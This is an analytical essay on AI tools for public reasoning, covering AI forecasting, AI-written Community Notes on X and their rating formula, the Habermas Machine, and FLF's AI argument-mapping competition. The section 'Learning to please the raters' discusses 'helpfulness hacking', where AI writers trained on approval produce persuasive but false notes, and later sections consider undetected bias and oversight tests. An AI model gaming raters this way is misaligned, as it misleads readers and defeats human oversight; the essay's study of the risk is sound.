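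The habits of AI developers won't help much in a minister's office, where the numbers are the obstacle. The other reason is more convincing, but it describes a way of becoming epistemically dependent on AI. An institution that adopts AI forecasts because it has replaced its experts with AI has fewer people who can tell when a forecast is wrong. Finnveden expects governments to be harder to work with than other users, and tentatively suggests improving the tools elsewhere first. He would also like people to build them inside AI companies, working closely with users whose decisions matter a great deal.

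Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. A policy researcher could ask exactly the question she cared about, give the system confidential documents and read a detailed explanation. This would address the complaint about irrelevant questions, at least for people who know what to ask.

*The near term potential of AI forecasting* recommends publishing forecasts openly, partly because a product may not reach the people who need it. But publishing forecasts doesn't ensure that busy people will read them. When the former Treasury official asked policy staff about the big forecasting reports that funders had paid for, most laughed and said they had no time to read them.

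### What would show that a forecast had been useful

By July 2026, Astral Codex Ten had announced that AI superforecasters had arrived. But an accurate forecaster reduces risk only if someone with the power to act does something different because of it. As Forethought puts it, "Even very good tools don't help if nobody uses them". *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* applies the same standard to human forecasts, judging them by how much they directly affect important decisions.

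*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* proposes checking for such effects by asking whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will have taken a costly, publicly documented action that relies on a project's work. For example, an AI company or government institute might use a group's tools for examining AI models in an official evaluation and say so. The same test would suit a forecasting tool. A regulator might delay approval of an AI system and cite the tool's forecast as a reason.

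Such a record would be far better evidence than a count of users, but the regulator might have delayed approval anyway. To test whether forecasts change decisions, researchers could ask officials to write down twice what they intend to do, and show them a forecast in between for a randomly chosen half of the decisions. The other half would serve as a comparison, since people sometimes change their minds without help. If officials revised 30 of 100 decisions with a forecast and 10 of 100 without one, the forecasts would have changed about 20. The researchers would then have to track how the decisions turned out, because a forecast can also change a decision for the worse.

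In the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, an economist who works on a platform for predicting social science results said that a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions was in preparation. The trial would suit routine choices, such as which projects to fund, but nobody can randomise hundreds of decisions about whether to halt a dangerous AI system. For those decisions, the best available evidence may be a dated note of what the official planned to do, written before they saw the forecast.

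## The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship and AI-written Community Notes

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) paid people while they worked out what to build, whereas Coefficient Giving asked applicants to arrive with a project. FLF's 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning lasted twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October, and offered each fellow $25,000 to $50,000, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. FLF described it as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Fellows would explore useful applications, draw up plans and build prototypes, then present them to possible funders, including FLF. FLF was also willing to help some of them start new organisations.

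In its announcement, FLF said the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk", because good reasoning and coordination would matter whether AI advanced suddenly or gradually. The fellowship's twelve weeks were long enough to build a prototype but much too short to learn whether it helped anyone reason better. FLF has since also held a competition, but the best evidence of what its money can achieve comes from a tool that reached the public while the fellowship was still running.

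### The first AI-written note

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted versions of it.

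In July 2025, X announced that AI systems could write notes too, under the slogan "Humans still in charge". Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, thought the company was insisting on this so strongly that it raised doubts. The first AI writer started on 2 September. Soon afterwards, a bot run by a small team wrote the first AI note shown to the public, according to *World's First AI Community Note* by nathanpmyoung, who led the work and says that a lead engineer at X confirmed the claim. He doubts that the team would have built the bot without money from FLF and, separately, from the investor Jaan Tallinn. People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks.

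The bot worked like this:

1. When enough volunteers had asked for a note on a post, X could send the post to the bot.
2. A search model, Perplexity Sonar Pro, looked for relevant articles and summarised them with citations.
3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a note, or decided that the post did not need one.
4. Claude then read the page the note linked to and checked that it supported the note.
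5. More filters removed notes on sarcastic posts, notes saying that something had *not* happened, and notes that mostly agreed with the post.
6. The remaining notes went back to X, where human volunteers rated those that X accepted.

The filter against saying that something had not happened was added because the bot tended to deny things after seeing only a handful of articles. The bot's instructions give the example of a rumour that President Trump had died. A good note says that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters, and gives the link. According to the instructions, a note calling the rumour false would be bad because he might have died since. The good note states only what its source supports and lets readers draw the conclusion, which should help people keep judging for themselves.

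Many of the bot's early notes were poor all the same. Its builder called it "mediocre", and X limited how often it could post.

### How ratings become a verdict

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. An early version of Birdwatch required 84% of ratings to be favourable, but even that was open to organised abuse. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which tries to predict every rating from four parts:

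predicted rating = μ + *i*(user) + *i*(note) + *f*(user) × *f*(note)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. (X later added "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5.) The terms mean the following:

- μ is how favourable ratings are in general.
- *i*(user) is how generous this particular rater tends to be.
- *f*(user) × *f*(note) is how well the note suits the rater's point of view. It is positive when the two factors have the same sign and negative when they don't.
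- *i*(note) is what remains, which is how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else. This is the note's score.

The program calculates the factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without data on the raters' political views. In practice, the factors closely follow the divide between left and right.

Suppose, for example, that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. A note needs a score of 0.4 to appear.

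| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Total | Note's factor | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches their ratings. Its popularity comes largely from its politics, so it stays hidden even though 90% of raters liked it. Note B is shown, although a smaller share of raters (80%) liked it.

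The real program also pulls every score towards zero, most strongly when a note has few ratings. If the pull had the same weight as five extra ratings in the example, Note B would fail with ten ratings, scoring 0.5 × 10 ÷ 15 = 0.33, but pass with forty, scoring 0.5 × 40 ÷ 45 = 0.44. A good note that arrives late, when fewer people are looking, can therefore stay hidden.

Notes chosen in this way seem to inform people. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to randomly chosen Twitter users and found that these users became less likely to believe the misleading claims. Another team found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Both studies looked at human-written notes, and neither result means that the formula measures truth. If four in five people on both sides shared a misconception, a note repeating it would score as well as Note B.

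### How much AI writers have added

AI took over much of the writing of Community Notes within a year. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the public data, the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. According to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, a single AI system, X's own Community Writer, was writing 52% of them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X's owner, SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes appearing each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived.

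This growth is impressive, but little of it can be credited to FLF. X had opened Community Notes to AI writers before the FLF-funded bot wrote anything, 32 AI accounts have since published notes for rating, and X had its own reasons to build the biggest one. The early bot may have encouraged others or helped X see what to fix, but it probably brought AI notes forward by weeks or months at most.

Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on which notes are compared. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own bot for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. The R Street study compared all AI notes with all human ones, as did De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) over a later period in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

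| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February – May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 – January 2026, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The broad comparisons favour AI partly because the two groups face different conditions. AI writers must pass a quality test before X publishes their notes, and they work from lists of posts that users have already flagged. Human writers can write about any post, however obscure, and many of them are beginners. On the same posts, however, Li and Bakker's bot was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post. Where a post had both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Over the whole sample, human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

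To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated one of each, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. Raters on the left, centre and right all tended to prefer the AI notes, though the preference was weakest on the right. The AI advantage seems real but small, at least for this bot.

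The AI writers' advantage is also only over the average volunteer, not the best ones. About 80 days after the first AI writers appeared, Indicator found that the busiest AI account had written 1,143 notes, of which 174 (15%) were rated helpful. The human with the most notes rated helpful had 105 out of 443 (24%).

### Speed

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that Community Notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. One study found that reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached, so a note that arrives after 80% of the reposts would reduce the total by only about 9%.

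AI has helped less with this than one might expect because, although a bot can write a note in minutes, people still have to rate it. The R Street study found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict and human notes 6.3, a difference that could be due to chance. There is also a delay before bots receive a post. In June 2026, the typical post was about three hours old when it entered the largest of the lists that X supplies to AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest and most selective. With about six more hours for a verdict, a post from the largest list would get its correction after roughly nine hours, by which time most people who will see the post may have seen it.

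X's Community Writer does somewhat better than its rivals. Its note came first 60% of the time on posts where another writer also proposed one. But people account for most of the remaining delay, and the obvious way to shorten it is to give them less say.

### Accurate notes that nobody needed

The most common complaint about AI notes is that they aren't needed. In the R Street study, raters gave this reason in half of all "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. Some of these notes were accurate. One gave the correct origin of a cartoon character on a post that was obviously a joke. Another stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had said there.

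Li and Bakker saw the same weakness in their own bot, which sometimes took jokes, satire and opinions literally. When raters disliked a note, they called it incorrect about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human notes (22.6%). They complained less often about bias and bad sources in the AI notes, which cited news agencies and fact-checking sites more often than human notes did and other posts on X less often.

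This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only raters' opinions. None of these comparisons had specialists check whether the AI notes were true, as the vaccine study did for human notes, and raters can't report mistakes they don't notice. AI notes are also longer and cite more sources, and the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a large amount of information can persuade people even when it is inaccurate.

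A wrong note can also do damage before anyone approves it. In October 2025, a proposed note falsely claimed that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never passed the rating system, but according to the Columbia Journalism Review, screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the claim before deleting it. Human raters can't stop people who see a draft from copying it, so more drafts mean more chances for this to happen, whether people or bots write them.

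### Learning to please the raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training AI note writers on the volunteers' ratings. A model would predict how people with different views would rate a draft, calculate the note's score from those predictions and reward the writer for a high score. The paper also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which the writer learns to produce notes that sound neutral and well sourced but aren't true. Debate is meant to solve the same problem in training.

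X has since built much of this. One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok, X's chatbot, with extra training on what people have found helpful. A separate model predicts whether raters will approve each draft and discards those that look likely to fail. After publication, another model tracks each note's ratings and can withdraw a poorly rated note after as few as three ratings. X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 a day, while one with 20% may submit 500.

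These measures save volunteers a lot of time. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer produces 52% of the visible notes while using only 22% of the ratings. But the measures reward approval at every stage, and approval is useful only if raters approve true notes more readily than false ones.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 notes a bot submits are false, and that raters approve 20% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. About 19 true notes and 0.25 false ones appear, so 1.3% of the visible notes are wrong. The bot then learns to write so convincingly that raters approve 40% of both kinds. Now 38 true notes and 2 false ones appear, so 5% of the visible notes are wrong. Rating no longer reduces the share of false notes, yet the bot's success rate has roughly doubled, so X would let it write more.

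There is no evidence that the bots have become more deceptive. They seem to check their sources, and X's software compares each link with the post and its pictures. But the published measures of success could not reveal deception, because both a better writer and a more deceptive one would have a high approval rate. Telling them apart requires someone other than the raters to check a sample of notes.

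Li and colleagues also feared that AI notes would become bland, since the safest way to please everybody is to avoid saying anything objectionable. They suggested rewarding bots for variety as well as approval. The problem would be more serious if bots also avoided subjects on which the truth offends one side. So far the opposite seems more likely. In the R Street data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were shown, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

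### Whether people will keep taking part

Community Notes relies on human judgement, so it needs people to keep contributing. In the R Street data, people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, which suggests that the bots were supplementing human notes. Miller and colleagues make a similar argument from June 2026 results. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had no human note, proposed or shown, and 30% had no AI note.

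They take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI's note, liked it and decided not to write their own. That may be true for some posts. For others, nobody may have been planning to write a note, or a volunteer may have given up trying to write one before the AI did. The figures would be the same in all three cases, but in the third, the system would slowly lose the people who know about breaking news, local events and jokes, where the bots are weakest.

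Some volunteers may already be leaving for a different reason: X's users can ask Grok directly whether a post is true. Indicator reports research showing that requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though the research did not show that Grok caused the fall. If it did, people were replacing corrections approved by both political sides with the answers of a single chatbot, which would be a more troubling form of epistemic dependence than relying on AI-written notes.

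Raters are even scarcer than writers. An earlier study found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of appearing, and more than half of undecided notes have fewer.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, a design that requires more human input. Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The revisions helped, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were among the most useful. Grok rarely adopted suggestions that only expressed an opinion. Yet only 1.8% of the notes were shown, a much smaller share than for human notes or ordinary AI notes. Even if each of those notes was on a different post, they would cover little more than 3% of the posts.

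The main problem was again a shortage of volunteers. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second. The participants were unusually experienced and politically polarised, and nearly 5% of their suggestions objected to any use of AI. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that reasoning tools will keep users thinking, because the version that gave volunteers the most to think about attracted the fewest of them.

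### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is another AI system that writes for people who disagree. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how fair discussion can lead to agreement. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, predicts how each member would rank them and presents the likely winner. Members then criticise the statement, and the AI revises it.

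People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. The groups were less divided after the discussions. A virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom produced similar results.

The Habermas Machine and Community Notes both look for wording that people on different sides will accept. The Habermas Machine is meant to produce agreement, and the members of a discussion group are the best judges of whether a statement expresses their own views. Community Notes uses agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, which is riskier because readers of a note about a vaccine or a war may not know whether it is true. The Habermas Machine could still mislead a group by nudging everyone towards a position that none of them would have reached alone, and the group's preference for its wording would not rule that out.

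### Who has the final say

Civic technology is the best of the three labels for AI-written Community Notes. The notes help the public inform itself, and they don't change the goals of any powerful AI system. They also pass the test of whether somebody with no interest in AI takeover would pay for them, since X does. X's training of Grok on ratings is capabilities work of a sort, but it teaches a narrow skill and probably doesn't bring dangerous AI closer.

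The work is arguably alignment research because it shows thousands of ordinary people controlling what AI systems may tell the public. Li and colleagues draw this connection themselves when they suggest that two AIs could debate a note's merits before a volunteer rates it, which they describe as scalable oversight. Unlike in laboratory experiments, the raters in Community Notes are real users, the AI writers compete with each other, and anyone can inspect the results. De and colleagues, who are based at a university, reran X's published scoring program on the system's entire history, a degree of outside checking that few AI companies allow.

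But volunteers have the final say only on the AI notes that the software submits. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest list of flagged posts contained 682,889. The Community Writer's models discarded most of them, wrote drafts for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Volunteers approved notes on 946 of these. People therefore judged the AI's work on about 1.3% of the posts, and the software ruled out an AI note on the rest. Volunteers influence the selection by requesting notes, and they can still write their own on any post. Even so, choosing which falsehoods to correct gives the software a lot of power. It could check one party's mistakes more thoroughly than the other's, even if every note it published was accurate and deserved approval.

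The scoring rule protects people best against a writer that takes sides in a familiar political argument, because raters on the other side will object. It gives much less protection against a bias that doesn't divide raters. For example, raters on the left and right may be equally unable to spot a note that plays down the dangers of AI, a bias that would suit any AI company. This is a practical concern at X, which runs the platform, sets the rules and writes over half of the visible notes. X's bot has to follow the same rules as other bots, and its code is public, which makes abuse easier to detect but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

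The notes are also unusually easy to check, because each makes a claim or two in a few lines and links to a source. Alignment researchers worry about AI systems whose plans or research run to thousands of pages and whose mistakes even specialists might miss. Success with the notes is weak evidence of success with work that hard to check.

Researchers would learn more about oversight from a small experiment than from another year of approval rates. They could take real posts and have an AI write two notes for each, one honest and one as misleading as possible while still citing a genuine source. Experienced volunteers would rate the notes on a private copy of the system, some of them after reading a debate between two AIs. The researchers would then count how many misleading notes passed, including some with a bias that neither political side had reason to notice. This would be alignment research,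 and it would also show whether years of rating notes make people better at catching a false one.

As bots write more notes, volunteers fall further behind in rating them, and R Street proposes AI raters to help. It would give AI ratings less weight than human ones, label them clearly and use several models to represent different political views. That might be a sensible way to sort drafts before people see them. But if AI ratings also helped decide whether a note is published, AI systems would be choosing the posts, writing the notes and helping to approve them. AI writers and raters trained on the same past ratings would tend to share blind spots, so the raters could easily miss the writers' mistakes.

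## The epistemic case study competition and AI-assisted argument mapping

A Community Note corrects one or two claims, but some disputes involve hundreds of interdependent claims, and a reader who understands every one may still lose track of how they fit together. Argument maps can help, but drawing one by hand takes a long time. In 2026 FLF, which had run the fellowship on AI for human reasoning a year earlier, held a competition for ways to use AI to do most of the mapping.

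### What is known about argument maps

An argument map puts each claim in its own box and links it to the claims it supports or opposes. Suppose a councillor says that the town should close its library on Sundays because few people visit then. The map shows this reason beneath the conclusion, along with a second reason the councillor never stated, that a library should open only when many people will use it. Neither reason supports the conclusion without the other. An opponent can dispute the visitor numbers, or accept them and reject the rule, perhaps because Sunday is the only day some families can come. In a spoken argument, people easily confuse these two objections.

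Before AI could draw argument maps, most research on the maps tested whether students reasoned better after learning to draw their own. Tim van Gelder and colleagues at the University of Melbourne taught a one-semester course based on mapping software. In 2004 they reported that students' scores on a standard critical thinking test had risen by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above nearly 80% of the class's starting scores. Claudia Álvarez Ortiz pooled many studies of critical thinking courses in 2007 and found a similar gain in courses where students practised mapping a lot, clearly larger than the gain in courses without maps. At Princeton University, Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and colleagues reported in 2018 that students in a mapping seminar had gained about 0.7 standard deviations relative to a comparison group on questions like those in the American law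 school entrance test.

These are large effects for a single course, but the studies have weaknesses. The Melbourne team mostly compared students with their own earlier scores, so some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice or from other classes. The Princeton study had a comparison group but did not assign students at random. Both courses included many hours of practice and feedback, which might have helped even without the maps. Van Gelder also helped develop the software.

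More importantly for AI, the students drew the maps themselves. Reading somebody else's map seems to help less. In a 2010 study, Christopher Dwyer and colleagues gave psychology students an argument as either a map or ordinary text. The map helped students remember the argument but did not clearly help them understand it. When an AI draws the map, its user skips the exercise that made up the successful courses, so those courses' results are not evidence that AI-built maps will improve reasoning.

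### The competition

Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) announced the competition on 4 June in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, with about $200,000 set aside for prizes. They argue that investigators seldom lack brilliance but more often lack the time and diligence to go through the background material, and that AI can supply both. AI tools already write research reports and keep notes, but mostly for one user at a time. FLF wanted knowledge bases that other people could check, correct and extend.

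Entrants could submit a program, a written procedure for people working with AI, or a shared format that would let different teams combine their work. FLF also welcomed critiques of promising approaches. The deadline was 19 July, a little over six weeks away. One person who had considered taking time off work to enter told FLF that the deadline was too soon.

The competition had three test cases:

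- **The origin of COVID-19.** Well-informed people have studied the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions.
- **Black holes.** Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists regard the question as closed, but their answer relies on a huge body of knowledge. A good tool would show what the answer depends on and where it is weakest.
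- **Eggs.** Whether eggs are healthy is a vague question, and much of the work lies in deciding what exactly to ask.

Judges would also consider how the tools handled other difficult cases, which made it harder to win by building three excellent maps by hand. The competition was part of a larger plan, described in *A Full Epistemic Stack*, for public infrastructure that would make it easy to check and compare claims and to build on other people's work. Forethought's idea of provenance tracing is similar.

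FLF also intended to use the results itself, whereas forecasters have often had trouble finding a decision-maker who wants their forecasts. Sourbut and Jacobson wrote that good tools could inform FLF's own strategy and so "move millions of dollars per year".

### One claim about eggs in three layers

Sourbut and Jacobson divide an investigation into three layers, which they call ingestion, structure and assessment. Ingestion means collecting claims and recording their sources. Structure means showing how the claims bear on one another, and assessment means deciding what to believe. Suppose, for example, that a newspaper says eating an egg every day raises the risk of heart disease by 20%.

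1. **Ingestion.** The AI records who made the claim and when, then follows it back to a study. The study covered only people with diabetes, which the newspaper did not mention. The AI finds the same figure on a health website and in a video, and notes that both took it from the same study.
2. **Structure.** The AI links the study to the claim. It adds an assumption that the claim needs, which is that people who ate eggs every day were otherwise similar to people who didn't. It then links an objection to that assumption, since the egg eaters also ate more bacon. It keeps the claim separate from similar ones, such as that eggs raise cholesterol.
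3. **Assessment.** The newspaper, the website and the video count as one piece of evidence. The crux, meaning the disagreement that would change the conclusion most if somebody resolved it, is whether bacon explains the result. A trial that assigned people to eat eggs or avoid them would help, but nobody has found one. The figure of 20% also sounds more alarming than it is. If 5 in 100 of these people would have developed heart disease anyway, daily eggs would make it 6 in 100. The study is therefore weak evidence about people with diabetes and says very little about anyone else.

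Separating the layers lets people share the parts they agree on. A vegan campaigner and an egg producer could accept the same record of sources and links but give different weights to the objection about bacon.

Mistakes in the lower layers carry over into the higher ones, however. If the AI misses the fact that everyone in the study had diabetes, a reader can assess the resulting map perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. At the 10% error rate that Ought estimated for Elicit's summaries in 2022, the chance that seven summaries are all faithful is

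0.9⁷ = 0.48

so a conclusion that needed all seven would be more likely than not to rest on at least one bad summary. Today's models presumably make fewer mistakes, and with an error rate of 1% the chance would be 93%. But a neat diagram with a source in every box may look as though somebody has already checked it.

### The Rootclaim debate

FLF chose COVID-19 partly because one dispute about it had left an unusually full public record. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf had founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle contested questions by calculation. Rootclaim concluded that the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, took the bet and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals (zoonosis).

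Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* recounts the debate, which lasted about 15 hours over three sessions. One judge had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and the other was an applied mathematician. Each received $5,000 for around 100 hours of work, and both decided Miller had won.

Rootclaim's method is Bayesian. It starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence:

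final odds = starting odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

Each factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. If someone starts with even odds, then finds one fact that is four times more likely under a laboratory leak and another that is eight times more likely under zoonosis, the odds of a leak become 1 × 4 ÷ 8, or 1 to 2.

According to Sourbut and Jacobson, six independent analyses of this kind, all using the same evidence, spanned 23 orders of magnitude. That means the highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. Nobody has to make an arithmetical mistake for this to happen. Miller argued that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first known case would be a vendor at the city's Huanan market, because about 1 in 10,000 of Wuhan's people were vendors there. Wilf thought the market was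 a likely place for an outbreak to take off, since it was crowded, cold and badly ventilated. Suppose another analyst found this persuasive and put the chance at 1 in 50. On this one item, the analyst and Miller would differ by a factor of 200. If two people differed by that much on each of ten items, always in the same direction, their final odds would differ by a factor of

200¹⁰ ≈ 10²³

If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either side, many would cancel out, and the gap would typically be nearer 10⁷. A gap as large as 10²³ would suggest that something was pushing all of an analyst's numbers the same way, perhaps a general leaning towards one answer or a single assumption that affects many items.

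### What a map could add

A map of the dispute could show which links account for the gap. If one link explains most of it, researchers know what to study next. If ten links contribute equally, as in the example, the analysts would still differ by a factor of 320 billion after settling five of them, so they would do better to look for a common cause of their disagreements.

In the debate, several of Miller's arguments relied on early known cases clustering around the market. Wilf replied that the authorities had found these cases because they had looked for patients with links to the market. Miller answered that the authorities began doing this only on 30 December, too late to affect the earliest cases. A map that linked all the arguments about clustering to this date would show readers how much may depend on a fact they can check.

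It would also help them avoid counting the same evidence twice. Three findings that each favour zoonosis by 20 to 1 together favour it by 8,000 to 1 if they are independent. But if all three only reflect where the authorities looked for patients, they may be worth no more than one finding, or nothing.

No map can say whether the right number for the market is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50. Wilf argued that odds as extreme as Miller's are rarely justified outside well-understood fields. His example was a DNA test with a one-in-a-billion chance of matching an innocent person. The real chance that an innocent suspect matches is far higher, because laboratories make mistakes and people plant evidence. The same reasoning applies to the market. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Miller had overlooked something that would make a first case at the market certain even after a leak. The chance of seeing a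 first case there after a leak is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 99, so evidence that seemed to favour zoonosis by 10,000 to 1 favours it by only about 100 to 1. But the 1% is another judgement. People who disagree about it will disagree about the answer, however well someone has drawn the map.

Both judges made Bayesian calculations of their own, but neither relied on them much. The mathematician wrote 30,000 words of reasons before doing the calculation, then doubted that the method was suitable. The other judge thought that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity". Argument maps have the same limitation. They help readers find where somebody made a judgement, but they don't make that judgement objective.

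People who weighed the evidence less formally, including the two judges, ended up much closer together. The blog's author moved from about 50% to 90% in favour of zoonosis, and a group of superforecasters who studied the question separately settled on 75%. They may all have made the same mistake, but a tool that put a number on every link and multiplied them could easily make a dispute look wider than it is.

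A written map might be fairer than a live debate in one respect, because a judge could look up a forgotten study or a late reply regardless of which debater had the better memory. Rootclaim complained that the debate format had favoured whoever had memorised more about the subject, and Sourbut and Jacobson agree that live video may not be the best way for a judge to study the material.

### How FLF judged the entries

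FLF's *Judging Criteria* lists seven things for judges to consider:

1. whether the entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case
2. whether it works on other kinds of question
3. whether other people can build on what it produces
4. whether it improves with better models, more computing power or more contributors
5. whether its method is clear enough to repeat and criticise
6. whether it stands up to biased readers and to sources that set out to mislead
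7. whether it changes how the judges think about the problem

An entry could win a top prize by doing very well on only a few of these. Judges were supposed to try each tool on a question that interested them and to prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished one with an obscure method.

FLF also told judges to first find out what an ordinary AI research tool, or a careful investigation with Anthropic's Claude Code, would produce on the same question. An entry had to be "meaningfully better than that". This rule was wise because a general model can already write a good summary of the research on eggs, and judges without a baseline might credit a new tool with work its underlying model would have done anyway. The baseline also improves with the technology, so a tool that beats it one year may not beat it the next.

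The sixth criterion comes close to assessing whether users can resist a tool that misleads them, though it is mainly about misleading sources. None of the seven measures how well people reason after they lose access to the tool. Sourbut and Jacobson also wanted procedures that could eventually run with little or no human help, and the criteria discouraged methods that depend on a single step designed by hand. This makes sense for mapping thousands of disputes, but people who only receive finished maps get no practice in making them.

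### HowTruthful

On 1 October, FLF announced in an update to *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (2026) that the awards totalled more than $200,000 and that it was still investing in the area. Under the criteria, "promising" entries could receive $5,000 to $15,000, "strong" ones up to $35,000 and "transformative" ones up to $50,000. FLF also expected to pay some entrants to continue their work, and estimated a 75% chance of such an offer for anyone who won $50,000.

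*$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) describes an entry that won the smallest of these prizes. Bruce Lewis had already built HowTruthful, a website that shows one statement at a time, with a five-point scale for rating how true it is and a list of reasons for and against it. Each reason has its own page, with a rating and further reasons, so a reader can keep going down until the claims are simple enough to judge.

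Lewis wanted people to make the final judgement about what is true, so had rejected every idea for adding AI to the site. Lewis got the idea for a compromise from FLF's three layers: AI would do the ingestion and structure under supervision, and people would still do the assessment. Lewis's entry was a set of instructions that let a user's own AI agent turn a document or video into linked statements. The agent has to rewrite each statement to make sense by itself, for example changing "It looks blue" to "The sky looks blue". When a statement comes from a video, the agent links to the moment the speaker made it, so a user can check the quotation in seconds.

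This arrangement gives people practice in weighing claims. They also rate the main statement themselves, which avoids the false precision of multiplying ten doubtful numbers. But they rate only what the AI gives them, as X's volunteers do with AI-written notes. If the AI left out the best objection, a user could rate every remaining statement sensibly and still be wrong about the main one. Lewis lets users override the AI's work, but they would have to know the subject or check the sources to notice an omission.

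FLF's judges disagreed about HowTruthful's interface. Some liked its simplicity and wanted the software behind it developed further so that many people could use it together. FLF called division over the interface "a theme!", which suggests that other entries split the judges too. Lewis concluded from the comments that the interface matters most. That may be true, but the disagreement also casts doubt on the way they were judging. If people who have thought hard about these tools can't agree on whether a display is helpful, somebody needs to measure how it affects readers' answers.

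Since the competition, Lewis has made it easier to publish a whole tree of arguments, and for other people to copy the tree and enter their own ratings. Two people who disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 could then compare their ratings statement by statement to see exactly where they differ, which would be useful even if neither changed their mind.

### Whether AI-built maps make people more accurate

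No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether AI-built argument maps make readers more accurate or only more confident, and the competition was not designed to test this. Its judges could tell whether a tool was new, clearly explained and pleasant to use, and could compare its output with that of an ordinary research tool. But their sense that they had reasoned better is weak evidence that they had, as it was for the Turkish students.

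Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, had raised the problem at an earlier event, where he asked how builders can tell that a tool improves people's thinking and isn't just fun to play with, according to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. The same article points out that building such tools has become much cheaper. Working prototypes are therefore no longer scarce, but there is little evidence about whether they improve thinking.

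A trial would have to measure confidence as well as accuracy, because a map could make people more accurate but also overconfident. Suppose that before seeing a map, people are right 60% of the time and say they are 60% sure. Afterwards, they are right 65% of the time but say they are 85% sure. Their average Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.27. Carro and colleagues found a similar effect in judges advised by a single AI.

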